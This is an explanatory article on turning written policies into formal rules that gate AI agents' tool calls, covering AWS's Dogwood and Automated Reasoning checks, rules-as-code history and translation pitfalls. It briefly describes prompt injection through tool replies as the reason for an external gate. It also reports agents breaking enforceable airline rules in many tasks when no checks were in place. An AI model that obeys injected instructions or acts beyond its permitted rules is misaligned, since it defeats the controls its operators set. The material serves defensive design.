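# Translating Written Policy into Formal Rules with Human Review, and Deciding Who May Edit Them

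## From written policy to enforceable rules: the background

Organisations follow written policies such as statutes, staff handbooks, refund terms and lists of what a clerk may approve without asking. To apply a policy in software, programmers have usually read the text and written code that does roughly what they took it to mean. The alternative is to translate the policy into formal rules, written in a language with exact semantics, so that a program can work out whether a case satisfies them. Governments do this with tax and benefits law, and companies now do it to limit what AI agents can do. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and carries it out by calling tools, for example to send a payment or open a case file. Language models increasingly draft the translation, but the people responsible for the policy have to approve it and keep it current, and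 most of them don't read logic or code.

### Formal rules and solvers

A formal rule such as "amount ≤ 2500" is either true or false for every value of its one variable. "Refunds must be reasonable" is a written policy but not a formal rule, because it doesn't specify whether $900 is reasonable.

Once a policy has this form, a solver can work on it. A solver is a program that takes a set of logical formulas and decides whether they can all be true together. That one ability is enough to check claims. Give the solver the rules, the facts of the case and the *opposite* of the claim. If these cannot all be true together, the claim has to be true, and logicians call it entailed. Now give it the claim itself instead of the opposite. If that combination is impossible, the claim is contradicted. If both combinations are possible, the claim is undecided. Suppose the only rule is that no refund exceeds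 $2,500, and the only fact is that Maria got a refund:

- Entailed: "Maria's refund was below $3,000."
- Contradicted: "Maria's refund was $4,000."
- Undecided: "Maria's refund was above $1,000."

In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues label these verdicts Valid (M ∧ P ⊨ C), Invalid (M ∧ P ⊨ ¬C) and Satisfiable (neither holds). M stands for the rules, P for the facts, C for the claim and ⊨ for "makes necessarily true". Their system, Automated Reasoning checks, is a service from Amazon's cloud-computing business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), that tests a chatbot's answers against a company's policy. It also checks for a fourth case, in which the facts contradict the rules. That check has to come first because every claim follows from a contradiction.

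Informal reasoning easily misses cases where the answer depends on missing information. An and colleagues give the example of a park's admission prices. A visitor over 65 with $35.40 asks to come in the low season, and a chatbot replies that the money is not enough. The visit costs $35.75 in cash, but the park also sells 60-cent credits that each count for a dollar at the gate. With 15 credits, the total drops to $35.34, even though using them shrinks the senior discount. Nobody has told the system whether the visitor will use credits, so the solver's verdict is undecided, with one worked scenario for each outcome. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two 2025 language models from Anthropic, accepted the chatbot's reply as valid.

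### A bank's refund rules

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* uses the example of a customer-service agent at a retail bank. The agent verifies callers, files disputes, moves money between a customer's own accounts, asks supervisors to approve charges, and issues refunds. Each of these actions is a tool call with named fields. The fields for a refund are an account, a charge number (`charge_id`) and an amount. The bank's compliance team already has a document of rules for human staff, including these two on refunds.

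**Rule A.** The agent may issue refunds only from 9:00 to 17:00 UTC, and only up to $2,500.

```
permit issue_refund
when   09:00 <= time_now <= 17:00
and    amount <= 2500
```

**Rule B.** A refund above $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that charge within the last 30 minutes.

```
forbid issue_refund
when   amount > 500
unless within the last 30 minutes
       request_approval for the same charge_id
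       returned approved = true
```

The notation is a tidied version of Dogwood, a policy language that AWS released as open source in 2026. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026), Dogwood rules, unlike those of its predecessor Cedar, can depend on what the agent has already done. Rule A needs only the refund call and a clock, but Rule B needs a record of earlier calls. Rule B includes the words "same charge_id" because without them, an approval for one charge would release a refund on any other. The gate compares the 2500 in Rule A with the amount in whatever unit the refund tool uses, so if the tool counts in cents, the bank's refunds would be capped at $25.

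Rule A is a permission and Rule B is a prohibition. AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* describes the conventions for combining them, which are not stated in either English sentence. The system blocks every action that no rule permits (default-deny), and a single matching prohibition blocks an action no matter how many permissions also match.

| Refund call | Rule A | Rule B | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
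| $300 at 10:00, no approval | permits | does not apply | goes through |
| $300 at 18:00, no approval | does not permit | does not apply | blocked |
| $1,200 at 10:00, no approval | permits | forbids | blocked |
| $1,200 at 10:00, approval 20 minutes old | permits | exception holds | goes through |
| $3,000 at 10:00, approval 20 minutes old | does not permit | exception holds | blocked |

The system still blocks the $3,000 refund after the supervisor approves it. The approval lifts a prohibition but does not itself grant permission, and no rule permits refunds of that size.

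Prohibitions override permissions because otherwise Rule A would let the unapproved $1,200 refund through at 10:00 and Rule B would have no effect. If somebody at the bank later adds a broad permission, say for all refunds to business customers, without thinking about approvals, Rule B will still block the unapproved ones. AWS gives this protection as its reason for writing prohibitions even where everything is blocked by default. The drawback is that a careless prohibition silently cancels good permissions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shop that permits refunds under $100 for gold customers but, in another rule, forbids refunds under $500 for gold and platinum customers. As a result, gold customers get no refunds. A solver can find such a clash by comparing the two rules as formulas, before it affects any customer.

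Because of default-deny, the bank also needs a third rule that lets the agent ask a supervisor (the table assumes one). Asking is itself a tool call, and neither Rule A nor Rule B permits it. AWS's *Temporal policies* explains that the system records a denied call as an error, while a condition like the one in Rule B matches only completed calls. With only Rules A and B, no approval could appear in the record, so every refund above $500 would fail.

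### The parts of the system

The system begins with a document, here the compliance team's list. A translator, usually a language model with automatic checks around it, turns the document into a policy model, which contains the formal rules, the variables they use, and a plain-language description of each variable. In the park example, one variable is `isLowSeason`, a true-or-false value described as applying to the day of admission. A human reviewer then compares the policy model with the document. AWS's authoring tool shows each generated rule next to the sentence it came from, because its automatic validation can establish only that a rule is well formed and uses names that exist. The document's owner has to judge whether the rule and the sentence mean the same thing.

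Approved rules go to the enforcement gate, software that sits between the agent and its tools and accepts or rejects each tool call the agent's language model produces. AWS argues that the gate should be outside the model because language models do not reliably distinguish data from commands, so a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's reply can override the limits in the model's prompt. The gate checks each call against the rules in the same way, whatever led the model to make it.

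The remaining parts, including the agent's language model and the translator, are learned components, whose behaviour comes from training. Some rules also contain learned components. For example, the bank forbids the agent to file a dispute whose description contains a Social Security number. Comparing fields cannot detect this, so the generated rule runs a trained detector over the text and blocks the filing if the detector's confidence reaches 0.2. The gate applies that threshold exactly, but the detector is statistical and may miss a number, and no solver can prove that it will detect one.

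This arrangement translates language into logic once for each version of the document, and again whenever the system checks a conversation or an answer. Suppose a customer writes at 10:00, "You billed me $800 twice, can I have one back?", and the agent replies, "Yes, right away." Before a solver can check this exchange, a language model has to work out that 800 is the refund amount, that "right away" means now, and that nobody has mentioned an approval. The solver then returns "undecided", because the result depends on whether there is an approval.

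A mistake in translating the document affects every case the rule covers, but a reviewer can look for it before the rule is used. Nobody can do the same for the translation of future conversations. An and colleagues therefore keep the two translations separate, so that people can vet the policy model once and then reuse it. Tool calls mostly avoid the second translation because the amount reaches the gate as a number, but the language model still fills in that number. Inputs the model cannot alter, such as a customer's status in a login token, are safer.

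### From the Nationality Act to language models

Lawyers were interested in turning written rules into formal logic well before software could do much with it. *The Legislative Recipe* (Ma and Wilson, 2021) traces the modern idea to Layman Allen, who proposed in the *Yale Law Journal* in 1957 that drafters use symbolic logic to find ambiguities. Allen found eight possible readings of a section of the American Uniform Sales Act on when a seller may rescind a sale, of which courts tend to adopt one. He later examined the word "unless" in a patent statute. In a refund rule, "blocked unless approved" can mean only that a refund without approval is blocked, or also that a refund with approval is allowed. Dogwood uses the first, weaker reading, which is why the $3,000 refund fails.

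*The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (Sergot, Sadri and colleagues, 1986) describes the classic program of this kind. The 1981 act defines who is a British citizen. In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, then a student at Imperial College, translated about 50 of its 73 pages without expert legal help. She used an extended form of the logic behind Prolog, a programming language built from if-then rules. The first clause became roughly this rule: x is a citizen if x was born in the United Kingdom once the act was in force and, at the time of the birth, a parent of x was a citizen or settled there. The program prompted its user for missing facts and could display the rules behind an answer. Vague phrases were left undefined, so an answer might be that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character.

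Later sections of the act repeatedly forced changes to the translation of earlier ones. Section 47, for example, makes some children legitimate when their parents marry afterwards, so "z is a parent of x" now needed a date, as did every rule that mentioned parents. The provision for abandoned babies was even harder to translate. It treats a baby found in the country as the child of a qualifying parent unless someone shows otherwise. Prolog's ordinary "not" treats a statement as false if it cannot be proved, a convention closely related to default-deny. A translation that relied on it throughout the clause would refuse citizenship to a baby whose parents are unknown, contrary to the act's purpose, and would do so without an error message. Sergot and colleagues concluded that consequences can be derived rigorously from the rules, but the rules themselves cannot be justified as rigorously and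 had to be found by trial and error. They also suggested that a bank might use the technique for its charges.

Governments took up the idea as "rules as code", a term that Mohun and Roberts (2020), in *Cracking the Code*, credit to New Zealand's Better Rules team. That team had rewritten two pieces of legislation as software in three weeks, according to Digital.govt.nz's *Global coverage of our legislation as code work*. Mohun and Roberts, writing for the OECD, argue that current practice is wasteful because each agency and business translates the government's written rules into code again, adding its own misreadings. They propose that governments publish an official machine-readable version alongside the text. Jersey LDO, the island's legislative drafting office, says the movement's members use the term for approaches that are sometimes incompatible.

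In 2020, Mohun and Roberts knew of no government using coded rules on a large scale, and they left open what legal status such rules would have and how to correct errors in them. The OECD's *Consultation on the digital provision of law* (2026) counts initiatives in seven countries, and its focus has shifted to whether governments will keep control of the legal logic as AI takes over state functions. Formalisation has also continued to expose gaps in legal texts. In *One Vote, Several Parliaments*, Coppola (2026) programmed three readings of Italy's electoral law and ran them on the 2022 votes. Under a more literal reading than the one used in practice, four deputies would have lost their seats to four other candidates.

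Until recently, experts wrote such programs by hand, as they did for Catala and OpenFisca, two systems that *Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (2026) traces back to the Nationality Act. Language models can now write the first draft. In 2023, *LINC* described a division of labour that has since become common, in which a language model turns sentences into logic and a separate theorem prover does the deduction. In mid-2024, researchers at Georgetown University tried several models on food-assistance and Medicaid rules from seven American states. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* reports that the models could help write the code but needed outside knowledge and human oversight wherever the logic was complex. Models have improved a great deal since then, and commercial products have followed. Bayless, Buliani and colleagues (2025) posted the first version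 of the paper on Automated Reasoning checks in November 2025. The enforcement gate in the bank example became generally available in March 2026, with a translator from plain English (AWS, *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026).

Anyone who builds or audits such a system has to answer three questions. The first is whether the formal Rule B blocks the refunds the compliance team meant to block and no others. The second is who may change the rule. AWS offers the gate to security, compliance and operations teams as something they can adjust without touching the agent's code, so editing one digit can raise the refund limit for every customer. The third is whether the rest of the system follows when a rule changes. If the bank lowers its limit from $2,500 to $2,000, the gate can enforce the new limit as soon as the rule is live, but the agent's language model may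 keep quoting the old limit to customers because it is working from older instructions or training.

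## Deciding which rules can be put into logic

A compliance document contains a lot that no gate can enforce, such as background, advice on tone and duties that only a person can carry out. Someone has to sort it before anyone translates it. AWS sorts first because a language model may turn a rule that logic can't express into a formal one that passes every automatic check but enforces the wrong thing. The amount of text to sort is also growing. AWS's Greenlight service, in preview as of December 2026, drafts rules from procedures, runbooks and logs of past tool calls, as Pogorelec reports in *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026).

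### Splitting clauses and labelling them

Sorting begins by splitting the policy's clauses, which often contain several rules each, into single rules that the gate can enforce independently. Each single rule covers a particular tool or set of tools. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) split 20 requirements for a medical-records assistant into 43 single ones, five of which were duplicates.

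Splitting a permission carelessly can change what it allows. Suppose an editor turns the bank's Rule A into two permissions, one for refunds between 9:00 and 17:00 and one for refunds up to $2,500. Either permission is now enough, so a $300 refund at 3:00 goes through, and so does a $9,000 refund at 10:00 if a supervisor has approved it. The two conditions have to stay together in one permission. The editor could safely split a prohibition on refunds outside those hours and on refunds above $2,500, because each part would still block the refunds it covers.

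Each single rule then gets a label. Take Rule B and two vaguer sentences the bank might have written about approvals:

- Rule B is expressible as it stands, because it gives an amount and a time window.
- "A large refund needs a recent approval" is expressible after rewriting, once the bank has decided what counts as large and recent.
- "Supervisors should take care when approving refunds" stays with people or other controls, such as training and spot checks.

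AWS's translator returns only two collections, the rules it translated and the rules it set aside. A separate label for rules that need rewriting is useful because rewriting is a decision about policy. Replacing "large" with "above $500" determines which refunds a supervisor sees, so the document's owner should make that choice, not whoever runs the translator.

### Four reasons to set a rule aside

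Some sentences are not about an action. AWS gives the example of a rule that agents should act in the customer's best financial interest and exercise sound professional judgment. The rule mentions no tool, field or caller, so the gate has nothing to compare. AWS regards it as a real requirement that belongs in the agent's instructions, evaluations and training.

Other rules require an action, but the gate can only allow or block. For example, if a dispute description contains a Social Security number, the bank may want the system to redact the number before storing the note. The gate cannot do this. The bank's existing rule blocks such filings, so the dispute stays unfiled until the agent removes the number and tries again.

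Some rules are about an action and require a verdict, but still can't be expressed in the language. AWS's example is a ban on wire transfers on weekends and U.S. federal bank holidays. Dogwood can compare points in time, but it has no days of the week or holiday calendar. Later versions may close such gaps. InfoQ lists windows anchored to the clock and rules about what must eventually happen among the planned additions, so it helps to record which version of the language couldn't express a rule. In the meantime, the bank could add a tool that looks up whether today is a business day, and the gate could require a recent "yes" from that tool, just as Rule B requires a supervisor's approval.

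Finally, the gate may lack the facts a rule needs. A cap of ten transfers a day for each customer, counted across all of that customer's sessions, cannot be enforced because AWS limits a rule to the history of one session, and rewording the cap does not help. A slightly looser version, "at most ten transfers a day", is dangerous because it would translate cleanly but the count would restart with every new session. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* warns that the caller supplies the session's identifier and can therefore reset such a count. Rules also count events, not distinct people, so if the bank wanted two supervisors to approve very large refunds, one supervisor could satisfy a two-approval rule by approving twice.

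### Words that need judgement

A rule that uses a word like "reasonable" is hard to put into logic even when the gate can read the refund amount and the language can compare amounts, because nobody can say in advance which amounts are reasonable. Such words are called open-textured. Applying them takes judgement, and a new case can always raise a question that no earlier definition settled.

AWS advises authors to replace vague words, for instance by changing transfers of a "reasonable" amount to transfers of less than $10,000. Critics of encoding object that this usurps judgement, because whoever picks the number decides every case at once, whereas an official used to weigh each one. Defenders reply that a formal rule can leave the word undefined, take a person's decision as an input, such as "officer judged this reasonable: yes or no", and work out only what follows from it. The 1980s program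 for the British Nationality Act did something similar when it left "good character" undefined. Rule B combines the two approaches, since a fixed number determines which refunds need judgement and a supervisor then makes the decision.

An airline policy in τ²-Bench, a set of test tasks for customer-service agents, is a hard case. It forbids the agent to offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks. Suppose the airline cancels a flight and a passenger writes, "I had to pay for a hotel because of you. What are you going to do about it?" Clerks would disagree about whether the passenger is asking for compensation or complaining.

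Hong and colleagues suggest a precise substitute that blocks the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation". The passenger with the hotel bill then gets nothing. Neither does a passenger who writes "I would like compensation, please", because that reply contains other words. The critics are right about this version, because it checks for an exact word instead of what the passenger meant. Hong and colleagues themselves call it a weaker rule, and suggest deciding whether to adopt it by weighing the cost of implementation against the remaining risk.

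With a coded input, the gate blocks compensation until a clerk has read the passenger's message and recorded "explicit request: yes". This human reading answers most of the objection. But if the agent's own language model fills in the field instead, the gate only enforces that model's opinion. A clerk who sees hundreds of these messages a day may also start ticking "yes" without reading them.

The coded input meets only part of the objection. Suppose the clerk thinks the passenger did not ask for money but should have some anyway, because the airline stranded a family overnight. Under the written policy the clerk could take this to a manager, but the form has no box for it. A yes-or-no field lets the clerk judge whether the word applies, but not whether it should decide the case. Where exceptions matter, the form needs a third answer that refers the case to somebody with authority to depart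 from the rule.

### Preparing the text

Rules chosen for translation into logic usually need more detail than human staff needed. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* recommends removing boilerplate first. For dense prose, it suggests having a language model rewrite the document as if-then rules, mark which ones it inferred, and list the ambiguities it found. A person then has to compare the result with the original. This process doesn't work for statements like "refunds are handled on a case-by-case basis," which contain no rule to extract.

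AWS's advice on Dogwood rules comes down to a few things that the sentence has to state:

| What to state | Unclear | Clear |
|---|---|---|
| Time window | "recently" | "within the past 30 minutes" |
| Threshold and boundary | "several refunds" | "more than three refunds" |
| What the count is keyed to | "three transfers per hour" | "three transfers per hour from the same account" |
| Attempt or outcome | "after a transfer" | "after a transfer succeeds" |

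Whether a rule includes its limit matters only when a value equals that limit, which is often the case the rule exists to stop. In an AWS example, a cap blocks transfers once the total within five minutes reaches 3,000, so the third of three 1,000 transfers in that period fails. If the rule used "exceeds" instead of "reaches", the third transfer would go through.

A 24-hour limit applies to a sliding window, the 24 hours before each call, so a customer who uses up the whole limit at 16:00 has to wait until 16:00 the next day. If the bank wants the limit to reset at midnight, it has to state this in the document and use a different control.

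The difference between attempts and outcomes is easy to overlook. Under the bank's document, a transfer is blocked if it would bring the 12-hour total above $50,000, but the document does not specify whether blocked transfers count toward that total. AWS's translator counted every attempt, which AWS considers the safer reading for a cap. On that reading, if a customer requests $60,000 by mistake and the gate blocks it, the gate will keep blocking even $100 transfers for the next 12 hours. It is unclear whether the gate behaves this way, because AWS's documentation is inconsistent. In the post about authoring, denied calls count as attempts. In the guide to temporal policies, the system records a request event for each "authorized" request and an error event for a denied one. A bank can check by triggering a block on purpose and then trying a small transfer.

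Sentences that combine "and" and "or" conditions also need attention. "Managers or supervisors with fraud training may approve refunds" could mean that both groups need the training or that only supervisors do.

### Asking the author

Writers find it hard to notice what they have left out, but software can prompt them for it. *ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this for Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how quantities such as speed change over time in cars and robots. A trained detector looks for missing times, numbers and conditions. When it finds a gap, a language model generates a question for the writer and adds the answer to the sentence, and the detector checks again. A second detector then looks for sentences with more than one reading. For each one, a language model writes several candidate formulas, translates them back into English and compares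 the translations. The writer then answers a question about where the translations differ.

In the paper's example, one signal has to "decrease for the next 30 seconds" if another exceeds 0.2. The system asks how far the first signal should decrease, and then when the 30 seconds begin.

Ten people answered the questions in the main experiment. On two datasets, the resulting formulas matched 67% and 71% of the symbols in the reference formulas, compared with 53% and 57% for the best earlier system, which asks no questions. When Fang and colleagues ran the formulas on sample signals, the results agreed with the reference 83% and 85% of the time, compared with 70% and 74% for the earlier system. The full system took an average of 3.7 rounds per requirement on the first dataset. At that rate, a hundred similar requirements would take about 370 rounds.

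Just telling a model to ask questions did not reliably help. Fang and colleagues gave five general-purpose models the same task without the trained detectors. Compared with translating directly, all five did better on one dataset and slightly worse on the other. These models were from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may ask better questions. People also had trouble spotting ambiguity. Three computer science students with basic training in the logic correctly classified 72% of sentences as ambiguous or clear, compared with 93% for the detector. However, the detector had an advantage because it had trained on sentences that GPT-4o had made ambiguous by the same method as the test sentences.

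It isn't clear how well this would work for a compliance team. The ten people who answered the questions each had at least three years' experience with the logic, and the system handles only single sentences. It also treats a word like "high" as a missing number, so it would turn every "reasonable" in a refund policy into a threshold. A version for policy staff should accept "leave this to a person" as an answer.

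A good answer can still be translated into the wrong formula. In the example, the author replies that x₂ should fall by 0.5, starting when x₁ first exceeds 0.2. The paper's formula is F[10,150](x₁ > 0.2) → G[0,30](x₂ < 0.5), where F means "at some time in" and G means "throughout". Evaluated from the start of the run, it requires x₂ to stay below 0.5 during the first 30 seconds, which is not what the author asked for.

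### How much of a policy a program can enforce

Hong and colleagues judged by hand whether ordinary program code could enforce each of the 126 requirements in the rules for three agents. They found that it could enforce 93 of them, or 74%.

| Agent | Enforceable | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In-car voice assistant | 17 of 18 | 94% |
| Airline customer service | 42 of 51 | 82% |
| Medical-records assistant | 34 of 57 | 60% |

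The rest were mostly rules about tone, bans on making things up, rules about the order of a conversation, and rules that need common sense, including the one about compensation. Some of these can still be put into logic. A gate can require one tool call before another, but asking for a passenger's details before the trip details may involve no tool call. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could enforce that order by splitting the conversation between two agents, though this would require redesigning the system.

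An organisation should expect less than 74% of its handbook to become formal rules, because that figure excludes sentences that only give information or that no agent could fulfil through its behaviour. In the airline policy, 42 of the 120 sentences were enforceable, or about a third. The policies studied were also unusually precise. Of 80 agent safety and security benchmarks that Hong and colleagues reviewed, 49 gave the agent no rules and 19 gave only general goals. They found no precise policy for a medical agent and had language models write one. Ten of its 34 enforceable rules still needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug, before anyone could program them.

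The techniques they considered include fixed confirmation prompts and message templates, as well as allowing and blocking calls. Checking a tool call's inputs before it runs was enough alone to enforce about 61 of the 126 requirements, based on their reported percentages. They call the 74% a conservative lower bound because other techniques might enforce more.

Agents can break enforceable rules that appear only in their instructions. With the airline policy in its prompt and no checks around it, GPT-4o broke at least one enforceable rule in 52% of tasks, and the stronger GPT-5, from 2025, did so in 20%. Adding checks made those violations impossible, and the agents completed slightly more tasks. Hong and colleagues think this is because a blocked call returns an explanation, so the agent can try something else. For rules that code cannot enforce, they suggest using a second language model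 as a judge, which makes violations rarer but cannot rule them out.

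## Translating the document with a language model

Once someone has sorted the rules, a language model writes the first formal version. AWS has one pipeline for Automated Reasoning checks, which turns a whole document into a policy model, and another for the enforcement gate, which turns a list of rules into Dogwood or Cedar. Both pipelines include automatic checks that catch many bad drafts, but a draft can pass all of them and still differ in meaning from the document.

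### Building a policy model

In their paper on Automated Reasoning checks, Bayless and colleagues describe a pipeline that splits the document into spans of text, because language models reason less well over long inputs with irrelevant passages. For each span, a model picks out the statements that logic can express and writes types, variables and rules for them. The model's input includes its earlier definitions for that span so that it doesn't define the same thing twice. If the output is malformed, software returns the faulty lines to the model with the reason for the failure, and the model tries again.

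The park's price list is a small example. Admission costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season, and visitors can pay up to half of their "final admission" with credits. One of the types is an age class whose values include SENIOR. The paper prints two of the rules and these two variables:

| Variable | Type | Description |
|---|---|---|
| `isLowSeason` | true or false | Whether the admission day is in the low season |
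| `feeAfterDiscount` | real number | Fee with any discounts taken off, before tax |

The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard input language for solvers that puts each operator before its operands. Rule 1 is `(=> isLowSeason (= admissionFee (* 0.75 baseFee)))`, which means that in the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee. Rule 2 is `(<= (* 2.0 customerCredits) feeAfterDiscount)`, which means that twice the number of credits cannot exceed the fee after discounts, so credits can cover at most half of that fee.

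Rule 1 has no effect outside the low season. Without another rule for the rest of the year, the solver would treat a $3 ticket as possible in the high season and leave claims about the price undecided.

In the price list, "final admission" could mean the fee before or after the 10% tax. For Rule 2, the translator chose the fee before tax. For the senior in the earlier example, that fee is $38.13 with credits, so half is $19.06. Credits come in fives, so the visitor can use at most 15, and the cheapest visit costs $35.34. If "final admission" includes tax, half is $20.97, the visitor can use 20 credits, and the visit costs $33.14. A senior with $34 could therefore get in only under the second reading. The translator's choice appears only as the phrase "before tax" in a variable's description.

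Reviewers therefore have to check the descriptions as carefully as the rules. Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization*, point out that replacing every name in a formula with a meaningless symbol leaves the logic unchanged. A solver treats `isLowSeason` and `x17` alike, so only the description connects the variable to the calendar. According to AWS's *Automated Reasoning policy best practices*, the descriptions are also the main influence on whether the system later matches a customer's words to the right variable.

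The paper's park example seems to use one variable in two senses. `finalAdmissionFee` is $38.125 before tax in the scenario with credits, but $35.75 including tax in the scenario without credits. The inconsistency may be a slip in the printed example or a fault in the rules behind it. A type check would accept both uses, because both values are real numbers.

The choice of variables also limits what later rules can express. Brunello and colleagues give the example "Every student passed some exam". A translator can write this as a relation between students and exams, or give each student a single property, "passed some exam". Both are correct, but with the second version, later rules cannot refer to a particular exam.

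The logic in Automated Reasoning checks has numbers, true-or-false values and fixed lists of options, but it cannot express "for every person" or "there is a person". A policy model therefore describes one case at a time. The 1980s program for the British Nationality Act could reason about any person x and any parent z. In a policy model, the same clause would need a variable such as `hasCitizenParent`, and somebody would have to work out its value separately. Bayless and colleagues accept this limit because documents written for people rarely need anything more complex.

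### Joining the pieces

The language model often gives the same thing different names in different spans. It might name a variable `isSenior` in the park's discount paragraph and `visitorOver65` on a later page. Software turns the text of each variable into an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then groups variables whose embeddings are close and merges each group into one variable. If two spans use the same name for different things, the software renames those variables. Finally, it rewrites the rules with the new names and removes exact duplicates.

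Variables with similar descriptions can still mean different things. Suppose the software merged `admissionFee` with `feeAfterDiscount`. The senior discount takes 40% off and adds a $10 processing fee, so the merged fee would have to equal 60% of itself plus $10, which is possible only at $25. But Rule 1 sets the same fee at $37.50 in the low season, so the solver would treat every low-season visit by a senior without credits as impossible. A check for overall consistency would miss the error, because the rules could still all be true together for a younger visitor.

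The opposite mistake is to leave `isSenior` and `visitorOver65` separate. A fact recorded under one name then doesn't apply to the rules that use the other, so claims that should be settled are left undecided.

Splitting the document can also separate a rule from its exceptions. Bayless and colleagues translated an airline's refund policy that begins with a rule against refunds for passengers who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom the airline denied boarding. The translator wrote both passages as unconditional rules, so a passenger denied boarding was both eligible and ineligible for a refund. The system reported a contradiction when it checked a question about such a passenger. Bayless and colleagues found this pattern repeatedly.

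After the merge, a linter (a program that looks for suspicious constructions) checks the whole policy model. It reports variables and types that no rule uses, rules that contradict each other, and groups of rules that share no variables with the rest. An isolated group can mean that the software failed to merge two names. Contradictions are the most urgent warnings because, according to AWS, conflicting rules make the policy return "impossible" for every request.

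A rule without an "if" is another possible fault. If the translator turns "visitors show a ticket at the gate" into the bare statement `hasTicket`, the solver will assume every visitor has a ticket. AWS advises keeping bare statements only for limits that always hold, such as an account balance never being negative, and rewriting or deleting the rest.

### The amount to review

Bayless and colleagues also ran the pipeline on a real 274-page document. The pipeline produced 600 types, 1,968 variables and 1,467 rules, or about seven variables and five rules per page. The counts rose steadily with the length of the document.

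At two minutes per rule and one minute per variable, reading everything once would take about 82 hours and would check each item only on its own. Finding the airline's contradiction requires reading two rules together, and 1,467 rules form more than a million pairs. The variables form almost two million pairs, any of which might be two names for one thing. Bayless and colleagues say that inspection gives strong assurance if somebody carefully reviews every rule, but that this is hard when many complex rules interact. To help, they offer a view of the rules in structured English and several kinds of testing.

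AWS has since added ways to trace rules back to the text. According to *Automated Reasoning policies now include references to the source document* (2026), reviewers can see which part of the original document each rule and variable came from. *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* describes a fidelity report that breaks the document into single statements with line numbers. For each rule, the report lists the statements that justify it and gives an accuracy score. Reviewers could start with the lowest scores, although a rule based on a confident misreading may also score well.

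Reviewers also need to work from the document to the rules, because someone who reads only the rules won't notice a sentence that the translator skipped. They can use the line numbers to look for statements that no rule cites.

### Writing Dogwood

AWS gives the Dogwood translator a schema generated from the agent's list of tools, including each tool's arguments and results. The translator takes its variables from this schema, so it doesn't have to invent them and the pipeline needs no merging step. For example, it writes `amount` because the refund tool has a field with that name.

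Once the pipeline has split and sorted the rules, a language model translates those that Dogwood can express, and Dogwood's compiler checks each draft. If the compiler rejects a draft, the model receives the error messages and tries again, up to a limited number of times. Rules about past actions should also be few enough to read, since AWS allows at most 25 such rules in each policy engine, the store of rules behind a gate.

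AWS published the translator's output for Rule B, which requires a supervisor's approval for refunds above $500. The table shows it piece by piece, in order:

| Dogwood | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `forbid ( principal, action == AgentCore::Action::"issue_refund", resource )` | Block refund calls by any caller |
| `when { context.input.amount > 500 }` | if the amount is above $500 |
| `unless temporal { formerly within 30m AgentCore::Action::"request_approval"::response{` | unless a request for approval completed at some point in the past 30 minutes, |
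| `input.charge_id: context.input.charge_id,` | was for the same charge, |
| `output.approved: true } };` | and came back approved. |

The rule covers any caller because it doesn't restrict `principal`, which stands for the caller. In the line about charge numbers, `input.charge_id` belongs to the earlier approval request and `context.input.charge_id` belongs to the refund that the gate is now checking.

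The rule may be missing the line `eventResource: resource`, which restricts the match to events at the same gateway. AWS's guide to writing temporal policies requires this line in every pattern of this kind. AWS may have left it out to keep the example short, but anyone who copies the rule should add it.

The choice of the word `response` also matters, because the wrong word can break a rule without causing a compile error. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 at once, under a cap of $5,000. If the rule adds up responses, all three go through, because none has completed when the gate checks them. If it adds up requests, the gate blocks the third.

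### What the compiler and the solver can find

The compiler checks each draft's grammar and looks up its names in the schema. For Cedar, AWS adds a second stage in which a solver examines the rules as formulas, which is possible because Cedar has no loops and no memory of earlier calls. When somebody attaches a set of rules to a gate, the solver also checks how the rules work together, and the attachment fails if the solver finds an error.

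Each check stops some bad drafts and lets others through. The last column below contains mistakes that the check would accept:

| Check | Draft it catches | Mistake it accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar | A missing bracket | `permit` in place of `forbid` |
| Schema | `refund_total`, when the tool has only `amount` | `amount > 5000` in place of `amount > 500` |
| Solver, single rule | Tier is Gold and also Platinum | Tier is Gold, when the document has Platinum |
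| Solver, whole set | A prohibition that cancels a permission | A permission that nobody asked for |

The impossible tier comes from an AWS example, and the mistake behind it is easy to make when translating from English. "Gold and platinum customers may get refunds" means that either kind of customer qualifies. A translator that copies the "and" requires one customer to be in both tiers, so nobody gets a refund. The solver also finds conditions that are always true, such as AWS's example of a discount for orders of at least 100 items or fewer than 100, which covers every order.

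A rule that never applies is more dangerous when it is a prohibition, because the calls it should have blocked go through and the bank may receive no complaints to alert it. When a permission never applies, customers complain that they can't get refunds.

Dogwood's main addition is conditions on past actions. InfoQ reports that Cedar's analysis tools do not support these conditions, so the solver cannot formally analyze a set of rules that uses them. This affects Rule B and most of the rules that led AWS to build Dogwood.

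AWS's guide contains an example of a fault that could slip through. Suppose a bank wants a one-minute pause between transfers, and the translator writes a rule that forbids a transfer if there was a transfer `request` within the last minute. The gate counts the current request too, so the rule blocks every transfer. Replacing `request` with `response` fixes the rule. In a rule that doesn't depend on history, the solver would catch a prohibition that always applies.

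Experts can miss such mistakes too. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) sets out seven requirements for an agent that trades on behalf of a private bank's clients, with code for each. Several of the published rules do not match their own descriptions:

- The agent may trade only in a portfolio that a lookup of the client returned. The code compares client profile numbers and never looks at the portfolio.
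- Trades in one session may not exceed $60,000 in total. The code adds up a cost field from price lookups, so trades never count.
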